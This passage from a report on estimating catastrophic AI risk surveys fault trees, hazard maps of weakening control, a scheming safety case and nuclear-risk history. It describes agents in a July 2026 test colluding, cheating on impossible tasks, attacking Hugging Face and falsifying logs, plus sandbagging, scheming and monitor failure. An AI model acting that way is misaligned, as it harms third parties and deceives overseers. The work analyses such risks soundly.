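People may also respond better than the steps suggest. Carlsmith cites nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after a few well-known accidents. He expects smaller AI failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Soares doesn't expect this, citing the coronavirus pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars but, in his view, didn't lead governments to take obvious precautions against the next one. He also doubts there will be many warnings that involve a trillion dollars of damage, because he thinks a system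 that could do that much damage could probably take over. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this last point and has considered raising his figure for step 5.

### Fault trees and sliders

A fault tree can include several routes to the same failure, which a simple chain leaves out. In 2017, Anthony Barrett (not the Barrett of the safety-case studies) and Seth Baum published one for takeover by an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. They linked its branches, which cover the AI and the people who develop and manage it, to possible ways of reducing the risk. They offered the tree as a structure for later estimates.

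Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds a powerful enough system. It could acquire dangerous goals through a mistake in training (30%) or a careless change afterwards (20%), so the chance of at least one is 44%. Control fails only if the monitoring misses the problem (30%) and the emergency shutdown then doesn't work (40%), a combined chance of 12%. The overall chance of losing control is 0.8 × 0.44 × 0.12, or 4.2%. An analyst who forgot about careless changes would get 2.9%. Laying out the routes as a tree makes a missing one easier to notice, but all the numbers still come from judgement.

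Other researchers have turned Carlsmith's steps into an online model with a slider for each probability. Readers can enter their own figures and compare them with those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy consulted. The median reviewer's answers imply a risk of about 9%. Readers can also give more weight to reviewers they trust, or to general considerations such as the poor record of earlier predictions of doom. The model is useful for finding where two people disagree, but a fault tree is better for identifying what both have left out.

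The interactive model also lets readers replace each probability with a range. Wider ranges lower the median risk, but calculating expected loss requires the average, which can stay the same. Suppose each of six steps has an equal chance of a 30% or 90% probability, independently of the others. The median risk, with three steps at each value, is 2.0%, but the average is 4.7%, the same as if every step were at 60%. At least one analyst has concluded from the lower median that we probably live in a low-risk world, but that is mostly misleading for anyone making a decision. If the steps instead listed what has to go right, wider ranges would lower the median chance of survival and make the world look more dangerous.

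### Mapping hazards without probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues do not use fault trees, which trace an accident back to parts that failed. People could lose control of AI even if every part worked as intended, and the loss could be so gradual that no single event triggered it. The alternative is to map how people, rules and AI systems affect one another, and to look for dangerous combinations without estimating how likely they are.

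Carlucci and colleagues tried such an estimate in June 2026 for an invented but typical AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's own systems. They assumed that the company had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, restricted access and human code review. They counted control as lost if staff could no longer limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

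One of their methods was Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which other safety-critical industries already use. Analysts list the outcomes they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what. For each instruction, they ask what would happen if someone gave it wrongly, too late or not at all. In one scenario, the safety team orders the agent to shut down, but only after it has done the damage. The order was late because the approval process was slow or a warning sat in a queue, even though nothing had broken. The study mentions a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that makes a change every 20 seconds would make 90 changes.

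Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study ordinary variation in how people work. They ask what happens when several activities are all at the lax end of what is acceptable at once. Carlucci and colleagues found four ways that sound controls could weaken.

| Pattern | How control weakens |
|---|---|
| Drift | Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same time |
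| New model | The company upgrades the agent overnight, but the monitoring still suits the old one |
| Saturation | The agent writes more and more of the tests and documents that people use to judge its work |
| Anchoring | Reviewers read the agent's explanation with the code, and check that it did what it claims instead of judging the code afresh |

Drift matters for any later estimate because the same policies govern all the safeguards. Suppose a company has three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three. If a bad policy also disables all three 2% of the time, 2.1% get past, 21 times as many.

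Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to look for gaps in developers' published safety policies. Four important actions, including pausing a system, had no named person or team responsible for them. The policies named someone who could expand a model's use, but nobody who could reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have filled these gaps internally.

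None of this produces a probability. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank the hazards, because they had no operational data and a ranking would have looked more precise than it was. They worked from public documents, which describe how companies intend to operate. Other analysts might have drawn different diagrams. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do a good job, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately evades its monitors.

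The maps can still help an assessor who needs numbers, because they identify things a company could measure, such as the time from a warning to a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer and the number of old exceptions. These are much easier to estimate than the probability of a takeover. They also help an analyst check whether the safeguards in a fault tree are as reliable as assumed.

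### Can a developer show that its model is unable to scheme?

In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind tried to rule out scheming, a path to loss of control in which a model knowingly and secretly pursues a goal that its developer didn't intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as good as the best humans at avoiding oversight and had at least a basic understanding of itself and its situation. It tested the first ability in five ways and the second in eleven, and concluded that the model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming.

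This approach avoids the harder task of showing that the model has good intentions. But it works only if severe harm requires both abilities. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the model lacks at least one, but only 80% sure that severe harm requires both. The argument then gives the reader only 79% confidence that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, and more testing could add at most one percentage point.

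In July 2026, SaferAI published an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). It challenges this assumption with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and caused losses of around $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary checks without anyone having to hide anything.

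CrowdStrike is a good example, but the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm ($1 billion or at least 100 deaths). Both were accidents that people stopped once they noticed. They show that an AI system with the right access could cause severe harm without much stealth. They don't show that it could keep control afterwards.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The company also hadn't defined severe harm or explained who would use the model, and "internal" use at Google could include about 185,000 employees. It is also working to give future models some of the same abilities, so any argument that relies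 on models lacking them will stop holding.

The reviewers considered assigning likelihood ratios to the test results, as in the earlier hacking examples, but decided not to publish any because the numbers would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They used categories such as "weak" and "moderate" instead. This was probably the right choice, and it shows that even a detailed safety case is far from providing an input for a risk model.

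The review took six people a combined total of about four months of full-time work. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, so their criticisms aren't a neutral verdict either. They also praised Google DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. It is unclear whether the company relied on that argument when it released the model.

### Estimating how close an incident came

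Nuclear regulators have also had to estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied "precursors", which are incidents that could have led to reactor core damage but didn't. For each one, analysts use a model of the plant in which whatever failed in the incident is set to "failed" and everything else keeps its normal reliability. They then calculate the chance that the rest would have failed too.

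The next table gives an invented example with three safeguards.

| Event | Normal probability | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | 1 in 100 per year | Happened |
| The backup generators fail | 1 in 50 | Happened |
| Staff fail to restore cooling in time | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Core damage | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 20 |

Analysts can then add up the incidents' probabilities of core damage to estimate the accident rate, even if no accident has happened. Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years include this incident and ten milder ones that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The total is 0.06 expected accidents, or about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. Without the precursors, the Jeffreys prior from the first section would give about 1 in 2,000 for the same period without an accident.

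The method works only if analysts know what else would have had to fail, and how often it does. Nuclear engineers can start a backup generator hundreds of times to measure how often it fails. They also have many similar reactors whose operators must report incidents, so they can divide the number of incidents by the approximate years of operation to get a rate.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

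In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices to examine the incident, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

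OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated.

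Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 471*). This is a judgement about severity and should not be read as a 50% probability of takeover. An incident can be halfway to takeover and still have little chance of getting there if the hardest steps remain.

A precursor analysis would list what else had to happen. For example, the agents might also have had to want lasting power, avoid being shut down, and gain enough resources to stop people from recovering. Multiplying invented probabilities of 1% to 30%, 1% to 20% and 0.1% to 10% for these three conditions gives a range from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 170. A much narrower range would be hard to defend, because nobody has tested the remaining barriers as engineers test generators.

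The incident can raise some inputs more than others. Suppose an analyst's model had included a 5% chance that a developer's agents would attack another company without instructions. Replacing 5% with 100% now that this has happened would multiply the final estimate by 20, but the model probably assumed that the agents would attack to gain power, and these agents seem to have wanted a better test score. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July attack was much more serious than most of the behaviour METR described, but its apparent motive was similar.

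The incident seems to justify higher estimates that agents can coordinate, that they will ignore limits on their task, and that they will try to conceal what they did. It is also a reason to doubt any claim that similar agents couldn't evade oversight. It is much weaker evidence about step 5 of Carlsmith's argument, because people ended the incident and the damage was far below $1 trillion.

Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. It falls well short of the strict definition in the first section, which requires a nearly irreversible loss. It comes much closer to Carlucci and colleagues' broader definition, because OpenAI didn't stop the agents in time to prevent an attack on another company. Analysts who use the broader definition could now start to calculate a base rate, but it would be for a less serious event.

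Estimators would also need to know how many opportunities there were for such an incident. The 700 attackers don't count as 700 cases, because they were working together. Laplace's rule gives a 17% chance of another incident in the next run if this was the only one in ten comparable test runs, and a 0.2% chance if it was the only one in a thousand. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. That count would improve an estimate more than further study of this one attack.

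Some of the evidence is also uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. Platformer quotes them as saying they can't rule out that one of OpenAI's own models lied to them in its analysis. They noticed no specific lies, but they weren't confident they would have noticed them.

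Finally, an incident can change the risk as well as reveal it. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, Cotra said the incident might be the clearest warning shot we ever get. If Carlsmith is right about how people react to accidents, the response could make a later catastrophe less likely, and an analyst who only raised the estimate would overstate the risk. Soares expects developers to fix this particular problem and carry on much as before. What developers do over the next few years will be some of the first real evidence about which view is right.

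## How can an estimate be checked before the catastrophe it describes?

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they estimated the risk of a meltdown at a type of reactor that had never had one. Decades of operation have since provided a rough test of their estimate. Few other estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe have had such a test.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen of MIT led about 60 people in the three-year *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor. They used fault trees and event trees to examine thousands of possible accidents at American water-cooled reactors. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They gave their probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either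 direction, which put the rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 reactor-years.

The operating record at the time was far too short to test the team's estimate. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which by the rule of three ruled out only rates above 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate was 300 times lower.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the use of fault trees but couldn't tell whether the meltdown estimate was too high or too low. They were certain only that its error range was too narrow. Some flaws in the study made reactors look too dangerous, because Rasmussen's team gave staff little credit for improvising during an accident,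 for instance, as workers had done in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Others made reactors look too safe, such as the weak treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once.

Rasmussen's team thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an important accident. Lewis and colleagues answered that nobody can list every possible accident, and they doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the meltdown rate was far below the limit set by experience. The same doubt applies to any very low estimate of AI risk.

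In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Its chairman sent Congress a statement that the agency no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the study's estimates to compare one design with another.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators. Rasmussen's team had named both as important causes of meltdowns. The agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that the accident rescued the study's reputation.

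The accident supported the study's list of causes better than its estimate of how likely a meltdown was. American reactors had probably run for about 400 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was 2%, and even at the top of the study's range it was only 10%.

### What the later record shows

Defenders of the study thought its estimate was, if anything, too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that if the figure was too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. A 1981 article, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, concluded from operating experience that the estimate could not be too low. One of the article's three data sets included US Navy reactors, which are a generous reference class for commercial power plants.

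The worldwide record since then looks much worse. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors with core damage in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in every 1,900. If the 1975 estimate had applied to all those reactor-years, the chance of eight or more would have been about 1 in 700,000. At the top of the team's range, the chance would have been 4%.

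That comparison is unfair to Rasmussen's team, who studied only American water-cooled reactors. Three of the eight reactors Raju counted had other designs, and another three melted at Fukushima in Japan after the same tsunami. About 100 American reactors ran for four decades, or roughly 4,000 reactor-years, with one such accident. The 1975 estimate implies an 18% chance of at least one such accident over that period, so the American record alone is only weak evidence against it.

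Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) survey estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* and show that different ways of counting give very different rates. The table combines some of these estimates with Raju's figures and one from Rose and Sweeting (2016).

| What the analysts counted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Prediction in the 1975 study | 1 in 20,000 |
| Three major accidents, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 5,000 |
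| Core melts, according to Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one accident | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as three | 1 in 1,900 |
| A broader list of 11 damaged reactors | 1 in 1,300 |
| Only reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 1 in 630 |

Siu and colleagues, who wrote for the NRC, object to all such pooling because reactors differ in design and location, and owners have improved them after accidents. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, the model estimates in the NRC's survey range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 12,500. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on the models that the record is supposed to test. Rose and Sweeting also looked for signs that the industry had learned from accidents and found little or no effect.

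Raju was mainly testing manufacturers' estimates for newer designs, all below one in a million. He concluded that the record rules them out with near certainty, which goes too far if the new designs are much safer than the reactors in his data. His explanation of how such low numbers arise is more convincing. In 1966, General Electric estimated a one-in-a-million annual chance of catastrophic failure by assuming that three subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, independently of one another. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

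Simple expert judgement did no better. In 1957, government officials relied on a poll of experts to put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A severe accident meant a loss of coolant followed by the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment. The closest real cases are Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors, which amount to one large release in about 3,800 reactor-years by Raju's count. These accidents aren't identical to the one the experts assessed, but a difference of more than 200-fold is hard to attribute to definitions.

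### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, on the programme's 25th mission. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

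The first 24 missions could hardly have settled the dispute. The chance that all 24 would succeed was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the clean record slightly favoured the managers. The loss of the 25th mission reversed this. The full record of 24 successes and one loss was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 as under the managers' estimate. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or one in 68.

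An outsider who gave the two figures equal weight would have taken their arithmetic mean, about 1 in 200, which is only three times too low. The geometric mean, about 1 in 3,200, would have been almost 50 times too low. One case is weak evidence, but this one favours the arithmetic mean when people disagree because one side has misunderstood the system.

### Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

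NASA managers misjudged the risk of the Space Shuttle failing, even though it flew several times a year. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of human extinction from AI have even less support, and they consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

Induction from past cases, which car insurers rely on, is little help in estimating the risk of AI extinction. People looking for comparable cases end up with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, which provide almost no evidence about whether humans will lose control of a superintelligent system.

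A forecaster could also deduce an estimate from a reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Someone could extrapolate from small AI accidents, but the answer would depend heavily on how fast they assumed frequency falls with size. Suppose accidents that kill ten people happen once a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes accidents ten times rarer, one that kills ten million has an annual chance of 1 in a million. If it makes them only three times rarer, the chance is 1 in 729. The calculation also assumes that large accidents are bigger versions of small ones, which is doubtful for an AI takeover.

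That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's good record on other questions gives limited support to such an estimate, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and the usual scores barely penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score higher.

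Asking a forecaster only about rare events can partly test whether they overstate tiny risks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. A few hundred questions can therefore expose someone who habitually rates tiny risks at 1%. Exposing someone who rates them at 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions, and neither test would show whether the forecaster understands AI.

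Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is also narrower than their title might suggest. They accept that private companies may find such forecasts useful, but object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to the people affected. But allowing the open release of a powerful model also relies on a view of the risk, and the people who would suffer in a disaster could equally ask for that view to be justified. The criticism seems strongest against policies that make sense if the risk is 5% but not if it is 0.5%.

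### Did the tournament reveal the better forecasters?

Some questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had short deadlines, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the answers with events by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the subject experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

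The experts gave that result almost four times the probability that the other group did. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that AI achieved on several other tests, but these misses aren't independent, because faster general progress would explain all of them.

The tournament showed that both groups were poor at predicting the speed of AI, but it didn't show whether the experts' higher estimate of extinction was more trustworthy than the superforecasters' lower one. If superforecasters gave a low figure because they expected slow progress, they now have a reason to raise it. But they may also have thought that people would keep powerful AI under control, and a mathematics competition doesn't test that. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

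### When the argument itself may be wrong

A low estimate depends on the argument behind it, and the argument may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to include that possibility, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. The full risk is:

(chance the argument is sound × its estimate) + (chance it is flawed × the risk if it is flawed)

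Suppose a model gives a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000, or about 11 in a million. The table shows how changing one input affects the total.

| Model's estimate | Chance that the model is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
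| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |

Lowering the model's own estimate a thousandfold barely changes the total risk estimate. Finding and correcting mistakes in the model helps much more, so a second team's review could be more useful than another year of detailed modelling.

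The risk if the model is wrong is the hardest input to choose. One option is to use the estimate analysts would have made without the model. For reactors in 1975, the Jeffreys prior and 200 clean reactor-years give a risk of about 1 in 400. If the *Reactor Safety Study* had a 10% chance of being seriously wrong, the corrected estimate would have been about 1 in 3,400, which is inside the range of the later worldwide counts. The 10% is invented, and someone who already knows the outcome could easily pick a figure that works. Still, even this modest doubt would have raised the study's estimate almost sixfold.

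AI analysts have no equivalent of those 200 reactor-years, so they would have to use expert judgement. Suppose experts put the risk from a new model at 1% and a developer's detailed analysis then puts it at one in a million. Readers would need about 99% confidence in the analysis to lower their overall risk estimate to 1 in 10,000, the break-even point in the release example.

The correction can also lower an estimate. If the risk is 10% if an argument is sound and 0.1% if it is flawed, and the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, the overall estimate is about 5%. Sceptics and worried people can both use the formula, as long as they hold arguments they like to the same standard as arguments they dislike.

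Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, so correcting for that possibility always requires a guess. That is true, but omitting the correction amounts to guessing that the probability is zero. Analysts can also get some evidence for the guess from how often similar studies have turned out to contain serious errors.

### Four partial checks

Jackson and colleagues found that validation is among the least developed parts of AI risk modelling, because the usual methods need outcomes to compare with predictions. They discuss several partial substitutes.

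Analysts can check an estimate using sensitivity analysis, as EPA's assessors do, to find where an error would hardly change the result. They can also repeat the exercise with different experts and check whether the same inputs matter most. They can rank the inputs by Shapley values, which average the effect of changing an input over every order in which analysts could make the changes. This would avoid a weakness of the step-by-step table for biological attacks, where the contribution of each change depends partly on its place in the sequence. However, the ranking can be stable even if the model omits the main cause of disaster.

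Analysts can also check individual components of an estimate before a catastrophe. The trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI tested one step of a biological attack. SaferAI's test with falsified estimates instead checked whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs.

Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates in reactor models generally agree with operating records, partly because analysts took the rates from such records. NRC researchers compared predictions with records for five types of whole safety systems. The two were reasonably consistent for four types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth.

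Even if each part of an estimate passes its own test, the total can still be wrong because the model leaves out a shared cause of failure, like the bad policy that disabled three safeguards at once in the loss-of-control example.

Comparing several models can expose such an omission if their builders made different assumptions. Weather forecasters also combine models, weighting each in proportion to how well it has predicted past weather. AI analysts cannot calculate such weights because they have no record of catastrophes. Some disagreements are also too large for averaging to resolve. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Their average is about half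 the higher estimate, so analysts would still have to choose between them.

The most direct check is backtesting, in which analysts run a model on past conditions and compare its predictions with what happened. For cyberattacks, they could give a model only the information available in 2023 and use it to predict losses in 2024. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources disagree widely about the damage from past attacks. If the experts are simulated by an AI model trained in 2025, its training data may include what happened in 2024. A model could also predict ordinary losses well but be badly wrong about the rare attack that causes most of the expected damage.

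Backtesting is weakest for extinction. If a past event had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so the historical record will show no human extinction however high the risk was. Beard and colleagues call this the "anthropic shadow". It doesn't affect smaller catastrophes in the same way, and analysts can partly get around it by studying near misses, as nuclear regulators do with accident precursors.

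Jackson and colleagues also recommend writing down every assumption in a risk model, with the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. A new AI model, a serious incident or a surprising trial result would then prompt a review of the assumptions it affects. Such reviews make it harder to keep using an estimate whose assumptions no longer hold, though they don't show that the original estimate was right.

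### The scenarios nobody included

Most risk models, including the earlier ones for cyberattacks and biological attacks, cover only a few selected scenarios. Touzet and colleagues add that published scenarios often leave out part of the path from the AI system to the harm.

If the estimate for each scenario is accurate, the model's chance that at least one of them happens is a lower bound on the chance of any catastrophe, because the model may omit other scenarios. Nuclear analysts kept finding risks that earlier studies had left out or covered only briefly. The 1975 study included only a brief analysis of the Browns Ferry fire, and later teams built detailed models of fires. Siu and colleagues also describe a French study which found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or running at low power can be comparable to the risk at full power. An analyst who covered only full-power operation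 could have missed about half of the total risk.

The total isn't always a lower bound in practice. Cautious inputs can make the included scenarios look too likely, and Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether these errors outweighed the omissions in the reactor study. Separate models can also count the same attackers twice, for example when a gang that would choose either ransomware or data theft appears in both models as if it would do both.

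A true lower bound on the risk can justify a precaution but cannot show that a system is safe. In the release example, the break-even probability was 1 in 10,000. If the known scenarios add up to 1 in 2,000, the developer should delay, and unlisted scenarios can only strengthen the case for delay. If they add up to 1 in 50,000, release is the better choice only if the known scenarios make up more than a fifth of the total risk. The 1975 meltdown estimate would have failed that test, since it was only about a tenth of Raju's worldwide rate.

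Jackson and colleagues likewise consider lower bounds useful for comparing defences, but think assuring safety requires an upper bound. Nobody can obtain one just by adding more scenarios, because there is no agreed way to tell when the list is long enough.

### Which methods hold up best?

Beard and colleagues reviewed estimates of 13 kinds of existential hazard and rated ten methods for producing them. Every source they found on AI relied at least partly on personal opinion. The table gives their ratings for the methods closest to those in the earlier sections.

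| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by past performance | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi or IDEA | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
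| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |

These are informal judgements by three researchers, not measurements of accuracy. When they wrote, nobody had used Bayesian networks to study existential risk directly, so that row describes what the method could do. Beard and colleagues also warn that a network's results can depend heavily on the modeller's starting probabilities when evidence is sparse, as it is for loss of control.

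The easiest methods mostly score worst on rigour, which is a reason to assess risks in stages. Weighting experts by past performance is an exception when there are no suitable seed questions, because it then takes more work than an ordinary survey but rates no better in any column.

Beard and colleagues particularly wanted researchers to replace unstructured surveys about AI with structured elicitation. The Delphi study and the persuasion tournament have since done much of this. They produced clearer questions and written reasons, which make an estimate easier to criticise. But at the end of the tournament, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction still differed by a factor of eight.

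## How do developers and regulators use these estimates?

Developers and regulators have to act before anyone can validate an estimate of catastrophic AI risk. Few decide by comparing a probability with a limit. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest because it requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can give those estimates in words rather than numbers.

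### What the EU Code requires

Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* can give quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimates. For example, a developer could give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage, or write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". The risk modelling has to be "at least state-of-the-art". That standard is hard to apply because researchers don't agree on what the state of the art is, as Jackson and colleagues found.

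The decision to release a model depends mainly on capability-based risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model hasn't reached. Developers can choose whether to add risk estimates to a tier's definition. They describe the safeguards each tier would require and agree to go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. A developer could therefore produce a careful numerical estimate and still base its decision on a test score.

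Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with their assumptions, and they can draw on aggregate forecasts produced with other developers. The Signatory Taskforce, where developers and the EU's AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, considered aggregate forecasts in March 2026.

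People can check these forecasts within a few years, which is an advantage over estimates of catastrophe. But an aggregate can hide the earliest date, which matters most. If five developers expect to reach the next tier in 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031, the median is 2029, and a regulator who plans for that year will be two years late for the first model.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that gives a "detailed justification" for why the risk is acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, as long as it can defend them.

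### How the EU enforces it

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

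The journalist Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta has not. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it can use another way to show its compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the questions as less simple than their title suggested. One set covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

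*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still gathering information in November, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and how they had changed their risk assessments in response. The newsletter also describes an open letter from civil society groups and researchers, who complained that the most demanding rules rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and how much computing power developers use. The EU could then check a developer's test scores, but a probability of catastrophe would still be much harder to check.

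### California's SB 53

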